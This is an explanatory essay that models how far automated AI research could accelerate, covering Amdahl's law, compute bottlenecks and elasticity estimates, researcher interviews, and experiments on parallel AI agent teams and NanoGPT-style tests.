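Suppose an AI laboratory spends 80% of each research cycle thinking, writing code and analysing results, and the other 20% waiting for experiments to finish. Automated researchers then take over. They think 30 times as fast as people, but the experiments take as long as before. Each cycle shrinks to

0.2 + 0.8/30 = 0.227

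of its old length, so research goes 4.4 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinkers would have to wait for the experiments, so research could never go more than five times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how little some programs gain from extra processors. If a share s of the work always takes the same time and everything else goes k times as fast, the speed-up is

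1/(s + (1−s)/k)

which can't exceed 1/s. Once thinking is fast, the waiting matters far more. Going from 30 times to 60 times human speed would raise the laboratory's speed-up only from 4.4 to 4.7, while halving the length of the experiments would raise it to 7.9.

Amdahl's law describes how much extra processors can speed up a fixed job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) contrasts this with John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people can use extra processors to do more work in the same time. An automated laboratory could likewise start other projects while it waits for a result. That helps if the projects are independent, but not if each experiment depends on the result of the one before. The number of experiments that must be done in sequence is the project's serial depth.

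Extra computing power can sometimes replace waiting. Say a project needs three week-long experiments in a row, each with two possible results, and each result determines which experiment comes next. The laboratory could simultaneously run every experiment it might need, with one for the first step, two for the second and four for the third. It would finish in one week instead of three, but it would have to run seven experiments. Finishing a ten-step project in one week would take 1,023 experiments. The researchers would also have to know in advance which experiment each result would lead them to try.

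A shortage of chips therefore makes waiting harder to avoid. It also undermines the original calculation, because a laboratory that completes its cycles 4.4 times as fast has to run 4.4 times as many experiments each month. If its chips are already busy, the extra experiments have to wait, and much of the speed-up is lost.

### When only people can do some of the work

Similar arithmetic applies to tasks that AI can't yet do. The ceiling on partly automated research introduced earlier,

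L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

is a more general version of Amdahl's cap. As before, L is the human workforce, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the ceiling by assuming that people move to the tasks where they are most useful. If AI does 90% of the tasks, everyone moves to the remaining 10%, and each of those tasks gets ten times as many people as before. When σ is 0, research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so the slowest tasks set the pace and research goes ten times as fast, which is Amdahl's cap for s = 0.1.

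When σ is 0.5, research capacity is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. With unlimited computing power, the automated tasks have infinite output, so their reciprocals are zero and add nothing to the average. The other tenth of the tasks have ten times their old output, so they add 0.1 × 1/10, or 1/100. The reciprocal of 1/100 is 100, which gives the earlier ceiling of 100 times the human workforce. The last column of the table uses the paper's central value for σ.

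| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

Some evidence against fixed proportions comes from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If coding and other work had to be done in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding could only have doubled the amount of code, because researchers would have had twice as much time for everything else. So σ must be above 0 if the new code is comparable to the old. Kwa thinks it is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean that researchers now code more than 23 times as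 fast as before and spend less than 17% of their time coding.

Lines of code are the weak point in this evidence, because AI may write longer code to do the same thing, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Fixed proportions could still be right if such excess made up three quarters of the new code, which seems high but not absurd. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

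The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more tasks. In the central calibration of *Efficiency vs Capability*, each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the share of tasks only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling about 11-fold. The paper also simulated many combinations of plausible values. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of these simulations, and in 80% of them, AI researchers' slow progress in becoming cheaper to run was a larger obstacle than their slow progress in learning new tasks.

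Full automation removes this ceiling, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run. The model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but leaves out the computing power for experiments, which the paper calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### A fixed stock of chips for experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this bottleneck with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the research labour, both equal to 1 today. The speed of progress is

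Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ−1)/σ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour becomes abundant. With K fixed at 1, the speed of progress can then never exceed

2^(σ/(1−σ))

times its starting value. The table shows how soon this limit affects progress.

| σ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
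| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 30 | 1,000 | none |

These ceilings are much lower than those for human tasks. People can move to other work when AI replaces them, but the chips in this formula already only run experiments. At σ = 0, abundant labour wouldn't speed up research at all.

Epoch AI raised this objection to a software intelligence explosion, citing an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, progress could become about six times as fast before rising difficulty slowed it down again. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times.

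Forethought gives several reasons why σ may be higher in AI research. The studies behind these estimates mostly cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research might raise it a millionfold. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Finally, long-run estimates tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually redesign production around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking machines might redesign research in this way within days.

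Forethought also finds the low ceilings themselves implausible. A σ of 0.71 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers, working with today's chips, could not make software improve even ten times as fast. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. Over that range, progress in the table differs only threefold with 900 times the labour, but about 40-fold with a million times the labour. So a shortage of chips might barely affect the start of an explosion and still stop it later. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

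This argument relies heavily on intuition about what superintelligent researchers could do, and a sceptic can accept a low cap on the gains from automation. Measurements from AI companies would be better evidence.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what companies bought in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Here, σ is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to staff, so companies should have used far more of it per employee if chips are a good substitute for people, and hardly any more if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

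The condition for an explosion on fixed chips depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, as in the standard model. If σ is 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share of research, which is why the earlier correction for computing power divided r by three. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

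They collected 27 company-years of data on headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimated training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With computing power measured in the ordinary way, their estimate of σ was 2.58, so chips and researchers looked like very good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all.

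The two results differ because training runs grew so quickly. A unit of computing power became much cheaper compared with wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. But an experiment at the frontier needed many more units, so it became more expensive compared with wages. If companies still spent a growing share on such experiments, they presumably couldn't do without them.

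Both results held up in most of the checks. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.30 for ordinary computing power and −0.01 for frontier experiments. However, another way of calculating chip prices lowered the estimate for ordinary computing power to 0.89, so σ is not reliably above 1 even in that version.

A more serious weakness is the data on research computing power. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, which should vary. The regression can then test only whether companies with equally large training runs employed fewer people when staff became more expensive relative to chips. They did not, so the estimate of σ is close to zero, but this is weak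 evidence that experiments are indispensable.

Newer figures on how companies divide their chips are very different. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that training the models they released made up a minority of what three companies spent on computing power for research and development.

| Company | Spending on R&D computing power | Share for final training runs |
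|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. At OpenAI it came to about nine times the cost of the final runs, not a third. Denain and Wu measured spending, though, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If the ratio had always been nine, Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ would stay the same, because a constant ratio drops out of the calculation. If it changed over the years, the estimates could change a lot, but the data cover each company at only one point in time, so they can't show whether it did.

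### Nine hundred times as much research labour

People who run these experiments also disagree about how much the experiments limit progress. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labour by 900. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

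The researchers estimated how much sooner they would have finished a past project, and how long the field would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress. The table shows their answers converted into speed-ups.

| Researcher | One past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the first 3 years' worth, 2 to 2.5 for 10, 3 for 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' worth |
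| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 |

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't make an enormous difference. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, while researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time.

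Forethought summarises the estimates as a 2 to 20 times speed-up in overall progress. By Amdahl's law, that means automation can't shorten about half of the work at the low end, and about 5% at the high end. In the formula for a fixed stock of chips, 900 times the labour doubles the speed of progress if σ is 0.5, and makes it 20 times as fast if σ is a little above 0.91. The five people's guesses therefore fit a ceiling on the speed-up of 2 times or of more than 1,000 times, depending on σ.

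The interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and the interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks the researchers' views best represent those of people who expect fairly rapid progress. Even in that group, one researcher expected that 900 times as much labour would make a typical project only 50% faster.

### The slow corporation

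*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) argues that automation would have a large effect on AI research. It compares three imaginary companies and asks whether removing labour would barely slow research down if adding labour would barely speed it up.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
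| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | typical after rapid hiring | similar to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. Each company has 10 million chip-years of computing power in total, so only the labour differs. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. To them, a calendar year feels like 50 years, and the chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their normal speed.

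The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. The post's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be severely held back but AutomatedCorp would gain little would need to explain what is special about the amount of labour companies have now.

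A possible explanation from economics is that cutting an input can reduce output far more than raising it by the same factor increases output. The post gives the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little from a hundred times the usual amount. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its staff, so it has 1/250 of the labour. Under the formula for a fixed stock of chips, with σ at 0.71, cutting labour 250-fold makes progress 57 times as slow, but raising it 250-fold makes progress only 4.4 times as fast. With σ at 1, both changes are 16-fold. The comparison is therefore reliable only if σ is close to 1, which the two sides disagree about.

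Companies can also move money between labour and chips until an extra dollar brings the same gain from each, which gives them a reason to operate near the point where both matter. The post replies that no salary can buy an employee who thinks 50 times as fast. Aliens who thought 50 times as slowly as people might wrongly conclude from their own laboratories that faster thinking would hardly help, and people could be making the same mistake. This is a good reason not to assume that human speed happens to be fast enough, though it doesn't show how much a speedup would help.

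The post also notes that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without either labour or chips becoming a hard limit. One commenter argued that the limit is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, which did not grow ten-million-fold. Another pointed out that this growth was gradual, so researchers had time to adapt. SlowCorp, by contrast, would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary training run in its week. A company that had always had such short deadlines would have developed one-day training runs and automated much of its testing. This commenter had no idea how well such a company would do, and so could draw no conclusion about AutomatedCorp.

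The thought experiment is least helpful on waiting time. It asks readers to ignore the fact that a training run on 50 times as many chips may not finish 50 times as soon, which one commenter found impossible to do. Ignoring this simplifies the comparison but leaves out how much of an experiment must run in sequence. The 20-fold estimate therefore reflects scarce computing power, and accounting for waiting time could lower it.

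### Learning more from each experiment

If experiments are the bottleneck, automated researchers will concentrate on getting more out of them, most obviously by running smaller ones. If tests at a thousandth of the full scale are good enough, researchers can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one frontier training run. Companies already test most ideas on small models first, and the interviewed researchers said that the main constraint on these tests is often the time people take to write the code. Automation would remove much of that time.

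Tests on small models can also mislead. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. Some ideas that improve small models make larger ones worse. A commenter on the slow-corporations post guessed that companies usually test new training methods at no less than a hundredth of the final scale.

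Whitfill and Wu show that shrinking experiments by a fixed factor doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. To keep avoiding the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from ever smaller ones.

In reply to a commenter, the defender of the slow-corporations post suggested that AutomatedCorp could instead plan for a final training run about a thousandth the size of the largest it could run, and do many experiments close to that smaller size. This would set the company back by the equivalent of a little over four years of ordinary progress in algorithms. If research went 10 to 20 times as fast, the company would make that up in about three to five months.

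Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same number of chips. AutomatedCorp, for example, might train a model comparable to GPT-4 in a week on 100 chips, so a tenth of its 10 million chips could train 10,000 such models at once.

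These efficiency gains don't increase the number of Whitfill and Wu's frontier experiments that companies can run, because companies use the same gains to improve their largest models. Forethought replies that the world's capacity for such experiments fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. That is strong evidence against a σ of zero, under which fewer experiments would have slowed progress regardless of the number of researchers. It's weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew at the same time.

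Researchers can also choose and run their experiments better, but estimates of the gain vary widely. The interviewees estimated that eliminating bugs, including experiments that address the wrong question, would speed up the experimental part of a project by anything from 5% to fivefold. They estimated that allocating staff and chips better would speed up a whole project by anything from 5% to 100-fold. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better judgement could help a great deal. Another thought that good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits further improvement.

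Some improvements need few large experiments. A company could use abundant labour to refine the software around a model, train many specialised versions of it, or produce better training data. Forethought stresses that only one of these routes has to work. If large experiments became the bottleneck, researchers would switch to whichever kind of progress needed the fewest.

### More chips and faster chips

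Computing power already seems scarce at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes it as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the chips that OpenAI devoted to training and experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had other uses for them.

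That month, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level since records began in January 2025. Coding agents probably contributed, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal. The data don't show how much each contributed or how long the experiments took.

So far, each improvement in AI seems to add more to research productivity than the last, which suggests that bottlenecks are not yet tightening. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, has raised research productivity by about 9%, and that this figure has been rising. Self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%. The paper lists several bottlenecks that could reverse the trend, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments,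 for training and for running AI researchers.

In practice, the stock of chips is growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In the formula for labour and chips, the ceiling on the speed of progress rises in proportion to computing power. If σ is 0.71 and computing power for experiments triples every year, the ceiling rises from 5.7 times today's pace to 17 times after one year and 51 after two.

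But ideas also get harder to find, so a higher ceiling on research input doesn't translate directly into faster growth. Once experiments are the limit, effective research input can grow only as fast as computing power. The earlier formula for steady growth, g = λn/β, then applies, where n is the growth rate of computing power. If r is 1 and computing power triples each year, software efficiency eventually triples each year too, which is about its recent pace. Automation would have brought a large burst of progress before then, but growth would accelerate further only if the supply of chips grew faster, for instance because AI was helping to design and pay for them.

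Faster chips shorten an experiment whose steps must happen in sequence, but more chips don't. An automated laboratory might therefore pay a high price for a few very fast chips, even if slower ones did more calculations per dollar.

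## How much faster does research go when more researchers work in parallel?

Suppose a laboratory has all the chips it needs and replaces one researcher with 100. The lone researcher would have improved the technology by 9% in a month. In the same time, the 100 researchers make it 3.1 times as good. That is equivalent to about 13 rounds of 9% growth, so 100 times as many researchers make about 13 times as much progress.

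Perhaps several researchers tried the same ideas, or perhaps they divided the work perfectly but got far enough ahead to meet harder problems. The standard research equation fits both explanations, because λ = 0.56 with β = 0 (duplicated work) gives the same progress over the month as λ = 1 with β = 3 (harder problems). But only the first pair of values would let automated research produce explosive growth with a fixed supply of chips.

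To tell them apart, we can compare how long one researcher and N researchers take to reach the same result. In the standard equation, N researchers progress N^λ times as fast as one at every level of technology, so the rising difficulty of ideas cancels out:

N^λ = t₁/t_N

where t₁ and t_N are the two times. If the lone researcher needs 13 months to match the group's one month, λ is 0.56. If it takes 100 months, λ is 1.

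This comparison should never give a λ above 1. One researcher with a perfect memory and 100 times as long could do each group member's work in turn, just as a computer can run 100 AI agents one after another. A measured λ above 1 therefore suggests that the lone researcher used the time badly.

### How many attempts are worth making

In the 1950s, the US Air Force had to decide how many competing designs to develop when nobody knew which would work best. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) modelled this problem mathematically for RAND, a research organisation that studied Air Force policy. The case for parallel projects was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

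For example, suppose a working design is worth $100 million, and each attempt costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success. The Nth attempt matters only if all the others fail, so it is worth

0.2 × 0.8^(N−1) × $100 million

Suppose each attempt at a design independently has a 20% chance of success, and the first working design is worth 100 times the cost of an attempt, while further ones add nothing. The expected benefit of another attempt then exceeds its cost for the first 14 attempts, which together have a 96% chance of producing a working design. If each attempt had a 50% chance, only six would be worth making. If the chance stayed at 20% but a working design were worth ten times as much, 24 would be worth making. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2007) likewise found that more approaches are worth supporting when the benefits are larger or when a single approach is less likely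 to succeed.

The Air Force could also start with seven attempts and make the other seven only if the first seven all fail. It would then need 8.5 attempts on average instead of 14, but it might have to wait twice as long. Scherer found that mixing parallel and sequential work in this way raises profits, and that using more than two rounds adds little.

Often every attempt succeeds to some degree, and the laboratory keeps the best one. Suppose engineers propose changes to the robot factory that would raise productivity by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the factory can adopt only one. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the expected gain from the best proposal rises with the number of proposals as follows.

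| Independent proposals | Gain from the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 17.7% |
| 20 | 19.3% |
| 100 | 22.5% |
| 200 | 23.7% |

Doubling the number of proposals from one to two makes the gain 28% larger, while doubling it from 100 to 200 makes the gain only 5% larger. In the standard equation, λ falls from 0.36 to 0.07.

These results depend on how common exceptional ideas are. If no single change could raise productivity by more than 25%, the gain would level off near 25%, however many engineers joined. But if the chance of finding an idea better than x fell only as 1/x², the best of N ideas would improve roughly with the square root of N, and λ would stay near 0.5. So when researchers work independently, λ stays constant only if a large enough search will always find extraordinary ideas. In Scherer's "dartboard experiment", where the values of ideas are skewed in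 this way, more trials are worth making when each one costs less.

### Agents working alone and in teams

With AI agents, experimenters can vary the number of researchers while keeping their ability the same. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested up to 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 tasks that a computer could score. The agents usually had 12 hours and worked either alone or in teams whose members could post results to a shared forum. The table shows four of the tasks, including one where teams did worse.

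| Task | One agent (average) | Best of 10 agents | Best of 100 agents | One team of 10 (average) | Best of 10 teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points in a network (score out of 100) | 52.1 | 69.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Completing formal proofs (% done) | 3.5 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Speeding up an attention program (runs per millisecond) | 7.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
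| Speeding up text generation (tokens per millisecond) | 0.72 | 1.77 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

The agents working alone behaved much like the engineers with independent proposals. On every task, 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the gain that 100 achieved. In the first row, a single agent's scores have a standard deviation of 11.8. A normal distribution with that spread would give a best score of 81.7 from 100 agents, almost exactly the measured value.

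In the attention program, agents scored higher when they could build on each other's discoveries. Scores for lone agents clustered just below 12, and going from 10 of them to 100 raised the best score by only about 5%. A simple forum was enough to lift this limit, and the average team of ten that used one scored 13.1. In Trammell's terms, the forum is a parallelization technology.

Adding more agents didn't keep improving results, though. Wang and colleagues tested teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and going from 64 agents to 100 lowered the score on all four. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

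Copying is a likely reason. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a discovery quickly, but it also leaves everybody working on the same approach. *Athanor* (2026) found that agents researching how to train language models mostly recombined known methods and settled early on one recipe.

The drop in results from 64 agents to 100 is weak evidence of a lasting limit. Wang and colleagues ran each of these large teams only once or twice per task. The forum's index also listed only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones, out of thousands, so a better way to search old posts might have let the larger team do more.

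Some attempts to improve coordination backfire. When Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work, the others had to wait for it and could share findings only through it. On a task to locate groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager.

Assigning work can still help. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, used an adviser that regularly read a summary of all the experiments and assigned new ones. Without its assignments, progress slowed and the workers repeatedly built the same features. Zhang and colleagues also traced a case of duplication in CORAL, an older system whose agents choose their own experiments. Two agents added the same feature to the same code and got the same score, then both worked on the next feature even though one had posted a note claiming it.

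Communication can make small teams much more effective. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on unfamiliar puzzle games. Three communicating agents solved games as often as 13 independent ones, and five did so as often as 33. But the team of five solved a game in only 8% of attempts, and most of its success came from a few games.

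They also gave four GPT-5.6 Sol agents 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it 99.4% accurate. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working independently and 2,461 for the best earlier program by a human.

In the puzzle games, independent agents did better than communicating ones when each had produced no more than about 400,000 tokens. On a set of computer tasks without a reliable way to rank unfinished solutions, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Much AI research has the same difficulty, because a promising result on a small model may disappear on a larger one. Experiments with automatic scoring therefore probably overstate how well large groups would work on such problems.

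### How much sooner larger groups finish

We can't infer λ from best scores after 12 hours, because the groups with higher scores have also reached harder problems. Some experiments come closer to comparing times.

Zhang and colleagues increased the number of workers from 1 to 15 while keeping the total number of tokens fixed, and the work finished 6.6 to 7.3 times sooner. On a task to speed up a program for a simulated chip, larger groups were far behind after a quarter of the token budget but ended with almost the same score as the smallest. If 15 workers get the same result about seven times as fast, λ is roughly 0.7. The best number of workers varied between tasks, so this figure doesn't apply to all of them.

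*Agensh* (2026) used many more agents, up to 1,024, to reproduce existing software. After six hours on pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51%, and 1,024 passed 55%. Eight agents had exceeded 30% by the 90-minute check, 32 by the 60-minute check, and 128 by the 30-minute check.

If those times are accurate, using 16 times as many agents made the work go three times as fast, and λ is about 0.4. But the checks were half an hour apart, so the true speed-up could be any factor above two. A document converter may also be easier to divide than research on a single open question, because it has many separate functions and existing tests define what each must do. Even software work isn't always easy to divide. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) found only a small gain in final score from letting a coding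 agent use parallel helpers.

Other results give values of λ that look too high. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system from Meta on 30 machine-learning competitions, with a separate GPU for each worker. Scores are the percentage of human competitors the system would have beaten, with standard errors of about 3.5 to 4 points.

| Workers | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
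|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four workers achieved in three hours what one worker achieved in 24, which is eight times as fast and gives a λ of 1.5. Going from four workers to eight brought no measurable benefit at 24 or 72 hours. Eight workers that didn't share results ended up barely ahead of one.

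Since λ shouldn't exceed 1, the lone worker was probably getting stuck. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that agents make smaller and smaller changes as their record of past attempts grows. In one experiment, an agent that had stopped making much progress on a programming contest problem improved its score by 1.6% when given 30 more proposals. When the researchers instead erased its history and kept only its best solution, it improved by 4.5% at about half the cost.

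Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the network task, where an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. The better of two independent agents scored 57.6 in six hours, using the same total agent time. So part of the apparent benefit of parallel work comes from starting fresh. A fairer comparison would regularly restart the lone agent from its best solution.

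Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts scores for other numbers of workers and hours. It fits their data closely, but it can't be used to look for a ceiling on what more workers can achieve in a given time, because they chose a formula in which the score approaches 100% as the number of workers grows, however short the time. Under this formula, the system could beat almost every competitor in ten minutes if it had enough workers, which is the assumption that Trammell rejects.

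In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at how much work has to happen in sequence. They allowed 60 attempts at each of five problems and split the attempts into rounds. Agents could see the results of earlier rounds and build on them. The splits ranged from five agents working for 12 rounds to 30 agents working for two.

Twenty agents working for three rounds did best on two problems, and groups of 5, 10 and 15 did best on one each. Thirty agents working for two rounds never did best, which suggests that two rounds were too few for these problems, even with many attempts in each. The results are averages of only three runs, but they fit Trammell's factory example.

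Virk and colleagues also let an orchestrating agent choose which earlier solutions to build on and how many agents to run at once, so it could try many approaches at first and then follow the promising ones for longer. On four of the five problems, this beat the best fixed arrangement with the same number of attempts. The orchestrator used a stronger model than the agents it directed, but it couldn't suggest ideas to them.

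If λ does fall as groups grow, one reason could be that they first divide up the work that is easiest to do in parallel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests modelling automated research with each additional researcher working on tasks that are harder to do in parallel. The experiments so far can't show whether λ would fall to zero among thousands or millions of researchers, or how quickly better coordination could raise it again.

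### Two tests with NanoGPT

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. NanoGPT is a small language model with its own contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. According to *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), contestants compete to train a small model on eight GPUs in the shortest time until its prediction error on a set of web text falls to 3.28.

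The test could use groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, all starting from the same code. Larger groups would get further and meet harder problems, so researchers should record when each group reaches each milestone, as well as how far it gets. The supply of GPUs would also have to grow with the number of agents, or the test would measure a shortage of chips instead of the effect of adding agents.

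If 100 agents cut the training time by 10% much sooner than ten do, but 1,000 do it no sooner than 100, the useful limit for the current tools is probably somewhere around 100. Repeating the test with better tools would show whether the limit rises. For example, suppose the limit doubles while AI software becomes three times as efficient. The exponent θ, which relates the two, is then ln 2/ln 3, or 0.63. With Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39, progress on fixed chips keeps accelerating only if θ is above 0.72, so this result would count against a lasting explosion. (The numbers are invented.)

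The closest published experiments use nanochat, a related project in which agents improve a script that trains a small language model for five minutes. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared teams of different sizes, in which some agents proposed ideas and others ran experiments. The original script scored 0.998, and a lower score is better.

| Agents | Final score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9777 |
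| 4 | 0.9778 |
| 9 | 0.9777 |
| 14 | 0.9821 |

Repeated runs of the same set-up differed by about 0.0007, so the decline at 14 agents is probably real, though Gao and colleagues ran each crew only once. Crews of two, four and nine agents scored the same, but the extra agents may still have helped, since a larger crew might have reached that score sooner.

The best team size also depended on the problem. On a drug-safety task, nine agents did best. On a protein-binding task, predictions from a team of two had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured values, compared with 0.51 for a team of 14. Gao and colleagues list signs that a team is too large, including duplicate proposals, repeated visits to dead ends and more communication without new improvements.

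Tan and colleagues compared one agent with four independent agents on nanochat at the same total cost, and both setups averaged 0.980. Each of the four agents had a quarter of the budget, so if they ran side by side, they could have finished in about a quarter of the time, which would imply a λ close to 1. But agents in these experiments tend to stall before their budget runs out, so the single agent may have wasted much of its extra time. Four communicating agents that periodically erased their histories reached 0.961.

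Agents have also worked on the NanoGPT speedrun itself for days at a time. But *Prime Agent* (2026), for example, compares software for running an agent and doesn't vary the number of agents.

Trammell's second test is to check whether researchers could have found past improvements independently of one another. People have broken the speedrun record many times. If each of 19 records depended on the one before, the work had a serial depth of 19, and a thousand teams starting together would still have had to go through 19 steps. If 15 of the improvements also work on the original code, a large group could have found those 15 in parallel and then spent its time combining them.

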